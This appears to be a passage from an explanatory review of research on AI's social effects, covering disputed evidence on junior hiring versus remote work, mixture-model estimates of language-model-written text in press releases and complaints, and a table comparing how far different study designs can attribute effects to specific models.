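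The data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Across states and occupations, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. Including remote work as well reduced this to 0.41 points, while the figure for remote work fell only from 1.69 to 1.42. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that had not.

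The timing gives some support to this account. According to the commentary *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Lambert and Schindler's chart shows the junior share declining from early 2022 and already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Lambert and Schindler describe a dip in 2020 and 2021 and then a clear break in late 2022. Even late 2022 is early for generative AI to have had an effect, since firms had barely begun to use it. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports similar results from the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

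Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran their own data with a method as close as possible to Lambert and Schindler's, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the data explain the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler rely mostly on online CVs and define "junior" by position, while the payroll study uses age. The payroll study also finds the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. It also finds that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks but not in those where Claude mostly assists them, a difference that remote work doesn't obviously explain.

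However, the payroll data may exaggerate the gap. A national survey covering 2022 to 2024 found a gap of 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The ADP payroll data showed a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 of the roughly 30 points they have lost since mid-2020, relative to the least exposed ones, only reversed that boom.

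Neither side has measured which firms used AI. Lambert and Schindler could observe remote work in job advertisements but had no equally good measure of AI adoption, and a poorly measured cause tends to look weaker than it is. Their simulations suggest that measurement errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their result. Their data end in 2025, but the payroll gap kept widening into 2026. Firms that adopted remote work also seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later, so it may not be possible to separate the two causes fully. Remote work probably explains some of the decline, and AI may too, but nobody has a reliable estimate of either share.

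Even if AI explained all of it, the result would be about AI in general. The main exposure scores come from ratings by GPT-4, and the evidence on automation comes from Claude conversations, but both are used only to classify occupations. They don't show which model, if any, a young person's potential employer was using.

### How much text models write

Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimate how much of the text in a large collection comes from language models. They don't try to identify individual texts, which is unreliable. They treat the whole collection as a mixture:

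observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × model text,

where α is the share from models. The human part of the formula comes from texts written before ChatGPT, and the model part from texts that a model has produced for comparison.

With a single word, the calculation is simple. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 per cent of human press releases and 9 per cent of model-written ones, and in 2.6 per cent of this year's. Then 2.6 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 9, so α is 1.6/8, or 20 per cent. In practice the researchers use many words. If P(x) is the probability of text x under the human or model word frequencies, they choose the α that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising the sum over all texts of

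log[(1 − α) × P_human(x) + α × P_model(x)].

The thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a version of the study that covers January 2022 to September 2024. By the end of that period, language models had written or helped to write roughly 18 per cent of the text in financial consumer complaints, up to 24 per cent in corporate press releases, nearly 14 per cent in United Nations press releases, and just under 10 per cent in small firms' job advertisements. The collections range from 15,919 UN releases to 304 million job advertisements, so sampling error is a minor concern for most of them.

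The assumption that human writing has stayed the same is less secure. If people have picked up "pivotal" from chatbots and now use it in 1.8 per cent of their own press releases, the true α in the example is about 11 per cent instead of 20. The estimate can also be too low, because newer models may write more like people. The estimates levelled off by 2024, and the researchers can't tell whether adoption had stopped rising or the models had become harder to detect.

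Even a perfect estimate of α would measure adoption, not harm. A customer whose bank has overcharged her may write a clearer complaint with a model's help and get her money back. To find out whether such help is good or bad, researchers would need to know what happened to the complaint and what she would have written without it.

The published estimates don't separate one model from another. Researchers could add a term for each model, but this works only if the models' word frequencies differ enough. If model A uses "pivotal" in 9 per cent of texts and model B in 8 per cent, the 2.6 per cent in the example could mean that A wrote 20 per cent of the press releases or that B wrote 23 per cent. Other words might help distinguish them, but frequencies also vary with the prompt and the model version, and people edit the output.

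### What each design could attribute

The table runs roughly from the strongest designs to the weakest.

| Design | Study | Level of attribution reached | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to variants of a model | Kirk and colleagues | One trait of one model, among participants | The variants were never released |
| Random assignment to ways of using one model | Fang and colleagues | None, as the revised version found no significant effects | No group without a chatbot |
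| Random assignment to a chatbot or another activity | UBC; *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | A chatbot product, with no overall benefit or harm detected | Small and short |
| National ban | Kreitmeir and Raschky | ChatGPT as a product, in the short term | People got around the ban |
| Withdrawal of a version | *The GPT-4o Shock* | Users' immediate reactions to losing one version | No measure of well-being |
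| More and less exposed forums | *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* | None, as posting did not fall | Covers only six months clearly |
| More and less exposed occupations | Brynjolfsson and colleagues; Lambert and Schindler | AI in general at most, and disputed | Overlap with remote work and education |
| Before and after a release | *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* | A change that coincided with one version | The users may have changed too |
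| Text mixture | Liang and colleagues | Use of language models in general, with no effect measured | Human writing may have changed |

None of these studies ties a society-wide effect to a single model version, and no published study appears to do so. Kirk and colleagues established effects of a specific change to a model, but only among people in their trial. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* found a change in public posts that coincided with a specific version, but couldn't show that the version caused it.
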